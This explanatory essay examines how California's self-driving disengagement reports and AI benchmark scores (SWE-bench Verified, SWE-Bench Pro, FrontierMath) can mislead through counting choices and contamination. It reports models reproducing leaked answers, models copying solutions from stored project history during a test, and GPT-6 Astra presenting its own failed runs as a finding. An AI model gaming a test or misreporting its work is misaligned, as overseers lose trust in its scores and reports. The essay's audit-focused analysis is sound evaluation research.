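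The regulation did not define "failure" or specify who or what had to detect one. If a car stops behind a parked lorry and never finds a way round it, the software may be working just as its engineers intended, so it is unclear whether this counts as a failure. The word "requires" left even more to the company's judgment. Whether safety required the driver to take over depends on what the car would have done otherwise, which nobody saw. The company had to estimate that from its own recordings, while the state received a short written description.

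Even the California DMV later described the rule in a way that doesn't match its text. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains why the agency abolished the reports, says companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Under the regulation's text, a routine deactivation with no failure and no danger didn't count. A company that followed the DMV's description would have reported far more events than one that followed the text.

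Companies did not have to include tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation in their disengagement reports, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They could also leave out cars in commercial service, which run under a separate deployment permit. For each disengagement during a test on public roads, the company gave the type of road, the cause, and whether the driver or the software had initiated it. It also reported each car's monthly mileage, so anyone could calculate the number of disengagements per 1,000 miles.

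### How identical software can produce rates ten times apart

The rate depends first on where and when a company drives. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, complained in 2020 that companies "carefully curate demo routes" and avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians to keep disengagements down, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, said in a blog post quoted by The Robot Report that it seeks out challenging places, and that disengagements there are "a good thing" because they reveal problems to fix. A company that does this will look worse than one that drives only in quiet suburbs and dry weather.

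The number of disengagements also depends on how companies instruct their safety drivers. Brad Templeton's blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* explains that companies train drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so they often do so unnecessarily. Vogt added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) summarises an analysis of the reports up to 2020, which found that test drivers had initiated 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uneasy or as a precaution.

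After the drive, engineers can replay a disengagement in simulation to find out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Templeton rightly praises Waymo for this, because the replay can distinguish a nervous driver's unnecessary takeover from a near miss. But if the company also uses the replay to decide which events to report, the reported disengagement rate depends on the accuracy of its own simulator.

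Together, these choices can have a large effect. Suppose two companies run the same software for 100,000 miles each (the figures are invented). The software gets into an awkward situation once per 1,000 easy miles (quiet roads in dry weather) and five times per 1,000 hard miles (crowded streets or heavy rain). One awkward situation in ten would become dangerous if the driver did nothing.

Company A drives three quarters of its miles in easy conditions and tells its drivers to take over only when danger looks likely. It replays every takeover and reports only those in which the car would have done something dangerous. Company B drives three quarters of its miles in hard conditions and tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. It reports all its takeovers except the half that were plainly routine or a courtesy.

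| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy miles | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Hard miles | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Awkward situations | 200 | 400 |
| Takeovers by the safety driver | 100 | 400 |
| Situations that would have become dangerous | 20 | 40 |
| Disengagements reported | 20 | 200 |
| Reported rate per 1,000 miles | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Roads and weather double company B's rate relative to company A's, the drivers' instructions double it again, and the review multiplies it by 2.5. Both companies could defend everything they did. If company A switched to software that gets into danger twice as often, its reported rate would still be one fifth of company B's. In the Bayesian model, the likelihood ratio of a low rate is close to 1 unless the reader knows how the company counted.

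Apple's 2018 figures show how much a company's counting rules can change its disengagement rate. Apple reported 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1.1 miles, while Waymo reported 0.09 per 1,000 miles, according to Automotive Fleet. Templeton explains that for the first half of the year Apple reported every type of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings. In the second half it counted only significant ones, and its figures improved greatly. The cars may also have improved, but nobody could tell by how much from the annual rate.

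### The 2019 figures and a taco truck

In 2019, Waymo drove 1.45 million test miles in California and reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Cruise drove 831,040 miles and reported 0.082, as Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles* records. These rates amount to about 110 events for Waymo and 68 for Cruise. With so few events, a gap of 8% could easily be chance even if both companies had counted in the same way on the same roads. If Cruise had classed six more of its events as routine, its rate would have been lower than Waymo's.

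People commonly used the figures to compare companies and to support the view that Waymo led the sector, according to a news report, *California's self-driving car companies cover 2.9 million miles in 2019*. Yet both leading companies rejected the measure in early 2020. Waymo wrote on Twitter that it "does not provide relevant insights" into its software and did not distinguish Waymo from its rivals. Vogt called the idea that disengagements meaningfully signal readiness for commercial use "a myth", and the report "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV", according to Claims Journal (2020).

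A year earlier, Waymo had sounded more positive about the reports. In a post about its 2018 results, Waymo (2019) wrote that they help the state understand how well a self-driving car is doing its job, and announced that its rate had halved to one disengagement per 11,017 miles. Its 2019 figure was better still, at 13,219 miles, so it wasn't complaining about a bad result, but its lead over Cruise had almost vanished. Waymo had driven more than twice as far as Cruise between disengagements in 2018, and only 8% farther in 2019. Its objections are sound whatever the motive, but it could have made them when it published its 2018 results.

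Journalists had already seen events that Cruise never reported to the DMV. In an Insurance Journal opinion column, *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up*, the industry analyst Edward Niedermeyer counted at least four missing from the company's 2017 report. On November 28 of that year, reporters from Reuters and Wired saw one Cruise car stop behind a taco truck that partly blocked its lane and another stop behind a bus. Both cars stayed there until their safety drivers steered around the obstacles. Morgan Stanley described two similar hesitations from November 30, the last day of the reporting year, so all four events fell within the period the report covered.

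Cruise may well have obeyed the rule. Nothing had broken and nobody was in danger, so on a narrow reading there was neither a failure nor a need to take control immediately. Niedermeyer asked how long a car can stand motionless on a public road before it counts as a failure. Cruise reported more than 100 events that year, so four more would hardly have changed its rate. But outsiders noticed these four only because they happened to be watching, and they don't know how many similar stops happened on other days.

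Researchers who tried to use the written descriptions also had trouble. Ward found 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports but only 312 different descriptions, because each company reused its own templates. Ward summarises a study in which researchers tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios and found them very repetitive and often too thin to reconstruct what had happened. In another, researchers criticised the wording and structure of the regulation itself. Ward used machine learning to sort the descriptions and attributed 1,926 of the disengagements to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. That count could reflect a real weakness of the technology, but a company that attaches the same sentence to hundreds of events strongly affects it.

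### What the reports were good for

The reports still gave the public yearly figures in a common format, including miles driven, that it would not otherwise have had. Filing was compulsory, and in February 2021 the DMV suspended Kaizr's licence because the company had tested on public roads without filing a report. The Robot Report, which covered the suspension, conceded that self-reported figures are always open to question but called them the best information available.

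The campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited an early set of disengagement reports to argue that self-driving cars were not ready to drive without humans, and the companies could hardly dismiss figures they had supplied themselves. In those reports, Delphi recorded 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or 57 per 1,000 miles, while Waymo's rate had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 miles in a year. A gap of nearly 300 times is hard to explain by counting rules alone, though Apple's later figure is a reason not to rule that out. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports to look for the technology's current limits and ways to deploy it more safely.

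Differences in how companies counted matter less for questions such as whether construction sites cause trouble, because an engineer can learn that from an incomplete list. A company's trend over several years is also informative if its roads and counting rules stay the same, although California never required that. Ranking companies was the weakest use of the data, and the DMV itself warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". When AI companies test for dangerous capabilities and no law requires them to report, they are under less pressure than self-driving car companies were, because they can choose both what to count and whether to publish.

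### What California measures since 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that abolished disengagement reports, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The definitions below come from the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for state legislators.

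| Measure | What triggers a report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a person takes over because of it | Testing with a safety driver, and commercial service |
| Immobilised vehicle | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and commercial service |
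| Braking event | The system brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and takes at least 3 m/s off the car's speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |

The thresholds describe sharp braking. Five metres per second squared is about half the acceleration of gravity, and 3 metres per second is about 7 miles per hour. At exactly 5 m/s², a car would lose that much speed in 0.6 seconds. Companies must also report their testing and commercial mileage every month, and send the DMV their crash reports. The new reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect.

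Self-driving car companies had a large part in the change. The DMV recorded that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reports and that companies had argued for reporting system failures instead. It agreed with them that disengagements include too many routine events. After comments from the industry, it also limited its draft rule on braking to faster roads and dropped a requirement to explain each event. The DMV reasoned that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. This is a fair concern, but many crowded city streets have limits below 35 mph, so hard braking there will stay out of the data.

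Under the new rules, the company no longer judges whether safety required the car to brake, because a sensor reading determines whether a braking event counts. Anyone with the car's speed record could check the company's list of these events. Companies must also report system failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened, so company A in the example could no longer use its simulator to reduce 100 takeovers to 20, at least where a malfunction caused them.

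That last condition is open to interpretation. The old rule also covered takeovers for safety whether or not anything had failed, while the new duty is triggered by a "malfunction". If a car misjudges a cyclist while its sensors and software are working normally, and the driver grabs the wheel, one company may call this a system failure and another may call it an error by a working system. The definition includes degraded performance, which is a reason to report the event. But the company still makes the first decision, and the takeovers it is deciding about may be the ones that matter most.

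Outsiders can see immobilised cars more easily, but this definition also seems to exclude some long stops. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, though they eventually completed their trips. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. A car that blocks a lane for twenty minutes and then drives on by itself does not seem to meet the definition, because nobody had to retrieve it or drive it. A company can also reduce the number of stops that end with a human driver by employing more remote assistants, who advise the car without driving it.

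A physical threshold can also distort the count of braking events. If a safety driver brakes just before the software does, no braking event appears in the data. Engineers can also tune the software to brake at 4.9 m/s², just under the threshold. Worse, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and doesn't brake produces no braking event either. Readers need the crash reports to tell whether a low count reflects smooth driving or poor perception.

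Companies also still choose which roads they drive on. Each of the three kinds of event comes with coordinates, accurate to about ten metres, so outsiders can see where problems occur. But companies report their miles only as totals for each vehicle, so outsiders can't calculate the number of failures per mile driven on busy streets.

The DMV can now ask for sensor data, video and the commands that the software issued before a system failure. This may matter more than any of the definitions, because the agency can use the recordings to check a company's classification. Police officers can also issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, so the DMV can learn about events that the company did not select. But after a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car and the DMV relies on the company to forward it.

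### Counting crashes instead

Accurate reports can still be poor evidence of which car is safer. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators collect such data to monitor companies, but readers treat them as if they were designed for comparison. They want anyone comparing two systems to start with the claim and work back to the data, asking whether the event represents the ability in question, how many opportunities each system had to fail, whether both faced similar conditions, and who decided what to record. Disengagement rates do badly on all of these except the number of opportunities, since the reports at least gave the miles driven.

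Crashes are much more closely related to safety than disengagements are, and people outside the company notice them. Police, insurers and hospitals may have records of a serious crash, so a company has less freedom to decide that it doesn't count. US companies already report crashes to the federal road safety agency, and the Assembly's paper counts 927 reports in twelve months. But the count alone is a poor measure of risk, because a company with more cars on the road will have more crashes. Lin and colleagues also point out that the federal data lack mileage and can include several reports of the same crash.

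The larger difficulty is that serious crashes are rare, and a simple calculation gives the number of miles needed to learn anything about them. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile, and assume it is the same for every mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

This falls to 5% when *pn* equals about 3, because e⁻³ is 0.0498. So *n* miles without a fatal crash give 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 3/*n*. If *p* were higher, the chance of driving that far without one would be less than 5%. The same bound holds for any series of independent trials without a failure. An AI model that fails all 40 exercises in a hacking test could still have about a 7% chance of solving the next exercise of the same kind.

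By Templeton's rough figures, Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no deadlier, a company would have to drive it three times that distance, or 240 million miles, without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, used a slightly lower rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in a 2016 study that Lin and colleagues cite. That rate gives 275 million miles. If a death occurs along the way, the required distance rises.

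Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's paper. If none of those miles had involved a death, the bound would exclude only a death rate above one per 20.5 million miles, about four times the human average. This assumes the car stayed the same throughout, but companies change their software often, and a strict reader would restart the count after every major update.

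Disengagements were attractive as evidence because they were frequent. One of the studies in Ward's summary found 178 of them for every accident, so a company could collect in months as many events as would take many years if it counted deaths. But frequent events are useful evidence only if they rise and fall with the rare ones, and no one could establish that across companies because each company decided what to count.

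Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so comparing them takes fewer miles. Templeton puts the human rate at one injury accident per 1.5 million miles, so 4.5 million miles without one would be enough for the same 95% bound. In a 2024 study discussed by Lin and colleagues, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers, and reported fewer injury crashes per mile. At Templeton's rates, average human drivers would have had about five injury accidents over that distance but only 0.09 deaths, so the study could provide some evidence about injuries but none of use about deaths. Over 61.5 million miles, the expected number of injury accidents is 41, which is enough for a fairly precise comparison.

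This is much better evidence than a disengagement rate, but its value depends on the human benchmark. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, and national averages include driving in snow, which a robotaxi in San Francisco hardly ever does. The analyst has to choose which cities, roads and types of crash to compare, and some choices favour the company. In the RAVE checklist, a group of researchers recommends that the crashes and miles in such studies match in geography, road type and operating conditions. Four of the checklist's fifteen authors had also worked on Waymo's crash studies. This overlap shows how few people outside the companies have worked closely with the data, though it doesn't make the recommendations wrong.

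Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence. Waymo could make the comparison because it knew exactly how far each of its cars had driven and under what conditions, which outsiders could not have learned from the public crash reports alone. But Waymo also benefits from a good result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude companies from such work, since that would often leave nobody able to do it well. They propose that companies explain their definitions and benchmarks openly, and that outsiders repeat the analysis where possible, with controlled access to the data if necessary.

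California's new rules should make such checks easier. An outsider can calculate a crash rate from the monthly mileage of commercial service and the reports filed for every reportable crash, without needing the company's cooperation. The company still supplies the mileage, but an auditor could expose a false total, whereas whether a car's hesitation behind a taco truck should have been reported is a matter of interpretation.

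### What Cruise left out

A company can change how even a well-known crash looks by choosing which part to show. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian landed in the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

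If the claims are right, Cruise showed officials genuine footage of a crash but left out what the software did next, with a person underneath the car. The part they saw showed a reckless human causing the collision and the self-driving car stopping in response. No definition of a reportable event would have helped, because Cruise had disclosed the crash. The officials needed the whole recording, which Cruise controlled.

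Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a driver, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi service. Under the 2026 rules, a test car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The DMV can ask for more data. But in the Cruise case, the dragging began after the collision, outside the period the rules require a company to record.

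## Benchmark contamination: tests whose answers reached the training data

An AI company can count every answer correctly and still report a misleading benchmark score, because the answers may have been in its model's training data. Companies copy much of that data from the internet, where people also post test questions and solutions, so this can happen unintentionally.

### Four ways a test can leak

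One of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified is to fix a bug in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Django's username checks should allow only permitted characters, but they accepted a name that ended in a line break. The fix changes the end of the pattern in each of two checks. This problem could have entered a model's training data in four ways.

Verbatim leakage means that the training data contain the benchmark's text word for word. A leaked solution is the answer without the test. Django's public code has contained the repair since the project adopted it, so training on that code exposes a model to the answer even if the benchmark is not in the training data. A paraphrased item is the same problem in different words, such as a translated forum post about the line break or a copy with renamed functions. Training on look-alike tasks means that the company collects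 thousands of other repairs from public projects, puts them into the benchmark's format and trains the model on them.

Training on tasks that resemble a test's counts as contamination only if the tasks are close variants of those in the test. Otherwise, the training may teach a real skill, and a coding test's score may fairly measure how well the model fixes small bugs in open-source code. The score is misleading if readers treat it as a measure of programming in general, which also includes deciding what to build and noticing when a request makes no sense.

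### How much a leak adds to a score

Let *s* be the model's true skill, *c* the share of tasks that leaked, and *r* the model's success rate on the leaked tasks. Then

reported score = (1 − *c*) × *s* + *c* × *r*

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's tasks without having seen the answers. If a fifth of the tasks leaked into its training data and it solves 95% of those, its score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95%, or 67%.

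The gain is *c* × (*r* − *s*), so weak models gain more than strong ones. With the same leak, a model whose true skill is 30% scores 43%, a gain of 13 points instead of 7. A leak that reaches every model therefore narrows the differences between their scores. If it reaches only some models, it can change their ranking. For example, a model with a true skill of 55% that has seen a fifth of the answers scores 63%, which places it above an uncontaminated model that scores 60%.

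A reader who sees only the 67% can't determine the model's true skill. It could be 67% if no tasks leaked, 60% if a fifth did, or 48% if two fifths did. The developer could narrow this down by searching its training data for the tasks. Outsiders rarely have those data, so they have to infer a leak from how the model behaves.

### How testers look for a leak

The table gives the kinds of leak that four common methods can catch when conditions are good.

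| Kind of leak | Recall probe | Fresh parallel test | Date split | Canary string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim leakage | Often | Yes | Yes | If the copy kept the string |
| Leaked solution | Often | Yes | Yes | Only if it came from the benchmark's files |
| Paraphrased item | Rarely | Yes | Partly | No |
| Look-alike tasks | No | Not if the format is the same | No | No |

In a recall probe, the tester asks the model for parts of the test it shouldn't be able to know, such as the second half of a question when given the first. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence of a leak because the model is so unlikely to produce one by guessing. If the model can't recite the text, that is only weak evidence that the test didn't leak, since a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Even a successful probe doesn't measure how much the leak raised the model's score.

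A fresh parallel test consists of new tasks written to the same recipe as the old ones. If a model scores 67% on the old tasks and 60% on the new ones, a leak is the obvious explanation, but the gap could also come from chance or from harder new tasks. With 500 old tasks and 200 new ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so chance alone could produce a 7-point gap. With 500 new tasks, the margin is about 6 points. Testers can check whether the new tasks are harder by running models older than the original test, which should do equally well on both sets if the difficulty is the same. A parallel test won't reveal that a company drilled its model on look-alike tasks, because the practice helps on the new tasks as much as on the old.

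In a date split, the tester compares a model's score on tasks that appeared before the end of its training data with its score on later tasks from the same test. A sharp fall at that date suggests that the model had seen the earlier answers. The tester has to trust the developer's date, and later rounds of training may have added newer material. The method can't work on the original SWE-bench today, because it came out in 2023 and all its problems are older than any current model.

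A canary string is a unique run of random characters that test writers put into every file of a test. A developer can delete any document that contains the string before training, and a tester can later check for contamination by asking the model to recite it. Filtering depends on the developer choosing to do it, and it misses text that lacks the string, such as Django's own code or a test question that someone pasted into a forum.

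### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising only slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

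In 49 of the 82 problems, the hidden tests required a detail that a correct repair didn't need. One of these problems came from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the task didn't mention that name, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests covered more than the task described. For example, the maintainers of SymPy, a mathematics program, had repaired three faults together, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. The other seven problems had various other flaws.

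The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. Scores may have levelled off near 81% because there was little room left for legitimate improvement. Yet the top score on Vals AI's results page was 97.0%. If that run covered all 500 problems, the model passed 485, including at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have become very good at guessing what the maintainers would write, or it may have remembered the answers from its training data.

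OpenAI first suspected that its own model had memorized answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. One required a Django setting called `edit_only`, which the task didn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django added this setting in about version 4.1, which came out after the task was set. A flawed problem can therefore help detect contamination, because a model that solves it has probably seen the answer.

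The company then tested whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recall the problems, using versions that don't reason at length before answering. For each problem, GPT-5 received the task and its official fix and had 15 turns to elicit details from the model under test. A second model graded how much the tested model revealed. In the strongest cases, another check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. Staff also read the examples the company published. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task for at least some problems.

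The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest a leak. Gemini received only the task's identification number and returned both the username problem and its repair, which is hard to explain without a leak. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the comment was in the project's public code before the repair, where a model taking the test could read it. GPT-5.2 had a hint that nearly described the repair. It wrote the right condition but put it several lines too early, so it may have reasoned its way to the answer. The audit establishes that answers leaked to all three companies' models, but OpenAI didn't report how many problems each model could recall, so the audit can't be used to calculate *c* in the formula or the scores the models would have earned without the leak.

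### The replacement lasted five months

In the same post, OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The recall probe had found leaks there too, but far fewer, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

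Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that required unstated details. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task specified one space and the hidden test required two. Other tests accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers gave as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. If every task they called broken for another reason had been impossible, an honest model could have scored at most about 75%. The leading model's score of 80.3% suggests that it passed some of those tasks, either by good guessing or through some kind of access to the answers.

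One such route, the stored project history that CAIS had found open to models during the test, didn't involve training. None of the four detection methods would reveal this kind of copying, but a person can easily see it in the record of the model's commands.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to doubt SWE-Bench Pro, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led it with 80.3%, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. But The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the project history. OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. After Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a different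 test, the agent's index score rose from 65 to 76, one point behind Anthropic's agent with Fable 5.

Outsiders built both sets of problems, but their independence from the developers did not ensure that the hidden tests were correct. A developer found most of the known faults because it had the engineers, the computing power and thousands of recorded attempts. With SWE-bench Verified, it was also correcting its own work, since it had chosen those 500 problems in 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate. The cost of such work is falling, though. OpenAI used AI agents to inspect the tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, run the tests and study failed attempts, and groups that don't sell models can now do the same.

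### An audit that starts from failures

The two audits differed in how they chose the tasks to review.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Selected for review because | o3 did not consistently solve them | An automated filter saw signs of a fault |
| Tasks reviewed by engineers | 138 | 286 |
| Judged faulty by engineers | 82 | 249 |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 34.1% |
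| Tasks without such a review | 362 | 445 |

Auditors who review only a model's failures can find good work that the test rejected, but they will miss bad work that it accepted. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 40 of those passes were incomplete repairs and 40 of the 100 failures were good ones. The errors cancel out, so the score of 80% is correct. Auditors who review only the failures would correct 40 real mistakes and raise the score to 88%, which is too high.

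Because the audit's tasks were chosen from those o3 had failed, contamination could also hide other faults. If o3 had memorised the answer to a badly flawed problem, it passed, and the reviewers never saw the problem. They would also miss a test that required a function name o3 tended to choose and its rivals didn't. Correcting only the flaws that lowered o3's score would then help OpenAI's models more than other developers' models.

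The filter for SWE-Bench Pro examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. It was designed to check successes as well as failures, and it did find some tests that were too lenient. The AI agents, whose findings a researcher then reviewed, judged 200 of the 286 flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. They named leniency as the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure. If agents tend to miss lenient tests, the filter may have missed some too, and these would be among the 445 tasks that no engineer reviewed. Engineers could help settle this by reviewing a random sample of those tasks. If they reviewed 60 and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the rest were faulty.

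### When a high score is bad news

Contamination raises a model's score, which can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the test. The model looks safer on a benchmark that counts how often it refuses harmful requests, and more dangerous on a dangerous-capability test, where success means it could do harm.

With a limit of 50% on the 40 hacking exercises from the hospital example, a model whose true skill is 35% scores 53% and crosses the limit if 12 exercises leaked and it solves 95% of those. Broken exercises have the opposite effect. A model whose true skill is 60% scores 42% and stays under the limit if a faulty target machine makes 12 exercises unsolvable. When the tests in SWE-bench Verified erred, they mostly rejected good work. A dangerous-capability test with the same faults would understate how dangerous a model is.

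A company that wants a high score therefore benefits from finding broken tasks among the model's failures, while one that wants a low score benefits from finding leaked answers among the successes. Both searches can find real faults, and the published corrections would still favour the company even if they were all accurate. The method OpenAI used on SWE-bench Verified would be most valuable on a hacking test, where every broken exercise it found would be a reason to think the model is more capable than its score indicates.

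A high score on a coding benchmark can attract customers and may also count as a warning under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Proof that the answers leaked into the training data doesn't always justify discounting that warning, because an attacker can still use a memorized method for exploiting a weakness in real hospital software. The score does overstate the danger if the model memorized only the hidden text from an invented exercise.

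### FrontierMath: a private test with one privileged reader

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI kept the problems private to try to prevent contamination, but OpenAI had paid for the set. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see their statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the results, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

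The arrangement was secret at first because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI gave it only ahead of announcing o3, which set a record on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these terms, although Epoch AI was free to tell them that an AI company was paying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3.

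Only a verbal agreement kept OpenAI from training on the FrontierMath problems, as Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. This is true for research, because a team that trains on its own test can no longer tell whether it is making progress. But the company also benefits from a record score when it launches a product.

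Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems, it could learn from them, for example by seeing which branches of mathematics to practise. It could also have hired mathematicians to solve the 50 reserved problems. The reserved set is also so small that it would clearly reveal only a very large leak. If a model scored 67% on 250 problems that OpenAI could see in full and 60% on the reserved 50, the margin of error on that 7-point difference would be about 15 points.

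Private tests also have fewer readers who might find mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the hardest part of the benchmark, reports errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, leaving 338. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), scores rose across the board after the correction and the rankings stayed broadly the same, so the errors had mostly made scores too low.

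Those mistakes could help detect contamination. If a model's answer matched an incorrect official answer, the model had probably seen the solution, since independent work would rarely lead to the same error. Epoch AI could search its old records for such matches, at least on problems where an ordinary slip would be unlikely to produce that wrong answer.

Rivals' results are some evidence that a model can do well without privileged access to the test problems. Claude Fable 5, from a company that has no access to OpenAI's problems, scored 88% on Tier 4 in Epoch AI's tests, according to ProPakistani. OpenAI later reported 98% for its own model in *GPT-6 Astra*. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so the two scores are about four problems apart. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Open problems make a good test in this respect because they have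 no known answers that could leak into the training data.

OpenAI concludes that the field needs more privately written tests, and points to its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work. Writing tests privately makes an accidental leak through the public internet much less likely, but it doesn't stop the developer that commissions a test from training on it.

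### Two models that nearly tie, until they go to work

Epoch AI has also built a test from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how people grade the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean the organisation could hand the task over to AI.

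This kind of grading catches mistakes that an automatic check could miss. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A tester who made the same mistake in a dangerous-capability test would report that the models were harmless.

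*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Contamination could produce this pattern. If GPT-6.2 Astra had been trained on more of the answers to public benchmarks, or on more tasks like theirs, its index score would overstate its ability at unfamiliar work. Hong and colleagues name training to the benchmark as one reason why scores and real work diverge, and compare it to teaching a pupil to the test. They also give reasons unrelated to leaks. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and their makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, without comparing those models with people.

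An index can also give similar totals to models with different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found this in the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics and trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. A research group's daily work requires a lot of programming and little advanced mathematics. The October version of the test has only a handful of task types, so large differences on two of them could account for most of the gap.

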